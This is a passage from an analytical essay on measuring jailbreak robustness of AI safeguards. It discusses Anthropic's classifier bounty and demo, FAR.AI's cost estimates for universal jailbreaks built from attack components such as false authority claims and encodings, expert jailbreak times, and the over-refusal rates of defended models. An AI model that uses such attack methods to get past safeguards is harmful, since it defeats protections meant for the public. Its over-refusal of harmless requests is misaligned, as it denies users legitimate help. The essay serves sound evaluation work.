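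Attackers' attempts are probably not independent either. Jailbreakers read the same forums and borrow each other's tricks, so 183 people may try far fewer than 183 different ideas. The chance of success also seems to have changed during the demo. All four participants who passed every level did so in the last two of the seven days, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time if each was equally likely to finish on any day. Participants had to work through the levels in order, which made late finishes likely, and the prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day may have attracted stronger attackers. For either reason, an hour of testing in the second week of a contest may be a stronger test than an hour in the first.

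The assumption that the tests used the same system and questions is false. Bounty participants needed ten answers while demo participants needed eight, and only demo participants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough. Both differences probably made the demo easier, so the true chance that the bounty would find nothing was likely higher than 58%. The prototype's strictness may have widened the gap in difficulty, but Anthropic published no refusal rate for the demo's version to compare it with. If the chance was higher than 58%, a thousand testers would have been too few.

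Grading added a little more uncertainty. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of submissions in the demo would have had a different outcome if the automatic grader had run again with better settings. Anthropic sensibly re-graded the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, because with only one success, a single changed grade could have doubled the estimated rate.

### Reporting effort in tries, hours and money

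A developer who claims only to have made attacks harder should plot the share of attacks that succeed against the attacker's effort. A single point, such as a 4% success rate after one try, can look excellent even if the rate rises steeply with a few more tries. Tries, hours and money each need their own curve because they limit different attackers. Tries limit an attacker whose account is banned after ten blocked requests, time limits a hobbyist, and money limits someone running an automated search.

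The curve should also include failed searches. Suppose five testers attack a defense. Three succeed, after 5, 12 and 30 hours, and two give up after 40 hours each. The successful testers average about 16 hours, but the whole group spends 127 hours, or about 42 hours per success. Leaving out the two failures would understate the work per success by more than half.

The best-known figures for expert hours come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Its testers counted a jailbreak as universal if it reliably obtained prohibited answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. They took 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later.

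If each time comes from a single search, the ratio is less reliable than it looks, because testers can get lucky. If a search has the same chance of success in every hour, one success after 7 hours is consistent with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. The difference between the two attacks is better evidence, because the testers used an already public weakness against the first model but had to develop a new method for the second. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours.

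Hours of expert testing can't be converted into hours of a public contest. The institute's specialists found a jailbreak in 7 hours and the demo's participants needed thousands, but both the systems and the people differed. Hours are useful mainly for comparing defenses that the same team attacks under the same rules. For such a comparison, the report should include the testers' experience and whether they began with a working method from an earlier project.

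Measuring testing in money lets an outsider check the figure against published prices. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as a false claim of authority or a way of encoding text, and combined these at random into 1,000 attacks. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects. That is a looser standard than Anthropic's, which required detailed answers to every question.

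The table shows how many of the 1,000 random attacks and how many of 500 expert-assembled attacks were universal, along with the estimated cost of finding a universal attack by random search.

| Model | Random attacks, of 1,000 | Expert-guided attacks, of 500 | Cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
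| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For the last two models, the cost is a statistical lower limit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the study, says that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find it "in this way", and that the result "is not a certificate of safety". Those qualifications matter because the building blocks can form more than 100 million different attacks. If the 1,000 tested were a random sample, finding no universal jailbreak among them would be consistent with up to 0.3% of all combinations working, or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

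The expert results also show how much the effort an attack takes depends on the attacker's knowledge. Against Gemini, 46% of the attacks that experts put together were universal, compared with 1.8% of attacks put together at random from the same parts. The experts had not tuned their attacks to any one model, so Timm and colleagues think tuning would produce still more universal attacks.

They also left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses, including the institute's automated search. Running that search against an earlier Claude model's classifiers cost $330, but developing it took months, so the first success cost far more. The $330 is probably closer to what the next success would cost someone who already has the software. Anyone who reports a dollar figure should therefore state whether it includes developing the attack.

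Reports should also include how often a successful attack works when repeated. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of inputs, three times each, and 67% of the replays succeeded against the model the sequences had originally worked on, compared with 12% against the other two models. An attacker who needs one answer can try again after a failed replay, but a jailbreak that works two-thirds of the time is less useful to someone who needs a long series of correct answers.

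### Matching claims to evidence

Developers can make four main kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The defense reduces the success of listed attacks | Success rates with and without the defense, on the same requests, with the same number of tries and a grader that people have checked | A rerun of the listed attacks with much higher success |
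| It withstands adaptive attack at a stated access and budget | Attacks tuned by people who know how the defense works, a curve that levels off before the stated budget, and a repeat by outsiders | An attack that exceeds the stated success rate within that access and budget |
| Nobody found a universal jailbreak in a stated effort | The testers' number and experience, their hours, queries and pay, the questions, the definition of "universal" and every failed search | Evidence that the record is wrong or leaves out a success |
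| It is secure in general | Only a proof that covers every possible attack | Any successful attack |

A static test is enough to support the first claim, which is modest but useful, for example to a company whose customers mostly copy jailbreaks from the internet. The circuit-breaker paper had good evidence for such a claim, but it claimed protection against powerful attacks that nobody had tried.

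For the second claim, "withstands" needs a number, such as a success rate below 5% after 1,000 queries per request. The test should go well past the stated budget, because an attack that succeeds just beyond the limit may soon succeed within it. Ten times the budget seems a reasonable minimum for automated attacks, where extra tries require little labor. That is less than the 58 times from the earlier calculation, so the claim should also state the highest success rate that is still plausible given the failed attacks. The second claim is the strongest that attacks alone can support, and it usually needs testing by an outside team to be believable.

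The third claim describes the past, so a universal jailbreak found a month later doesn't make it false, but does make it useless as a reason to trust the defense. Companies like this kind of claim because thousands of hours sound reassuring, but the same number of hours can mean very different things. Given the calculation for the bounty, companies should probably also state plainly what the test could have missed, for instance that it would more likely than not have missed a method only one tester in 339 could find.

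No experiment supports the fourth claim. A proof can sometimes establish a narrow property, such as that a program blocks every output containing a password from a fixed list. But nobody has defined "dangerous help" exactly enough to prove that a model answering open-ended questions will never give it.

All four claims should name the version of the model they apply to. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal jailbreaks on biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model had more universal jailbreaks overall under random search. A more capable model is not necessarily better protected, either. In data from a public attack contest, the AI Security Institute found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models.

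Every claim that a defense works should also state how much the defense worsens the model's responses to harmless requests. When Kuo and colleagues gave harmless instructions to three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ordinary version refused 0.1% of them, the SEAM version 2.6% and the TAR version 2.4%. They counted only answers containing stock refusal phrases, so the figures omit other evasive or useless answers. An extra 2.5 refusals per hundred requests may be acceptable in exchange for real protection, but a search over 96 simple edits mostly defeats SEAM.

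### One claim rewritten

In its 3 February 2025 announcement of its classifiers, Anthropic claimed more than its evidence supported. After describing the bounty and the prototype's problems with harmless requests and computing costs, it said it had improved the system to "achieve a similar level of robustness while greatly reducing these problems". The opening summary limits the similarity to "synthetic evaluations". Without that limit, a reader would naturally assume that the improved system had also withstood thousands of hours of human attack. Those attacks were on the prototype, and the published results for the improved version came from a fixed set of generated prompts.

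Using only what Anthropic and its researchers had reported by then, a defensible version would be:

In a two-month bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). None found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so we could not deploy it. An improved version, guarding the October 2024 version of that model, cut the success rate of 10,000 pre-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary conversations than the model did alone, which was not a statistically significant increase in a sample of 5,000. It also needed 23.7% more computing. We have not yet reported how the improved version performs against people who adapt their attacks to it.

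This version would not have needed correcting after the demo, though it is longer and less exciting than the original. It also reports each system's refusal rate separately, so readers can see that the strongest evidence of robustness came from a system too strict to use.

After the demo, Anthropic could have replaced the last sentence with the result. In one week, participants who passed at least one level spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking a version limited to chemical weapons, and one team found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic would also have needed to report that version's refusal rate to show the defense's drawback.
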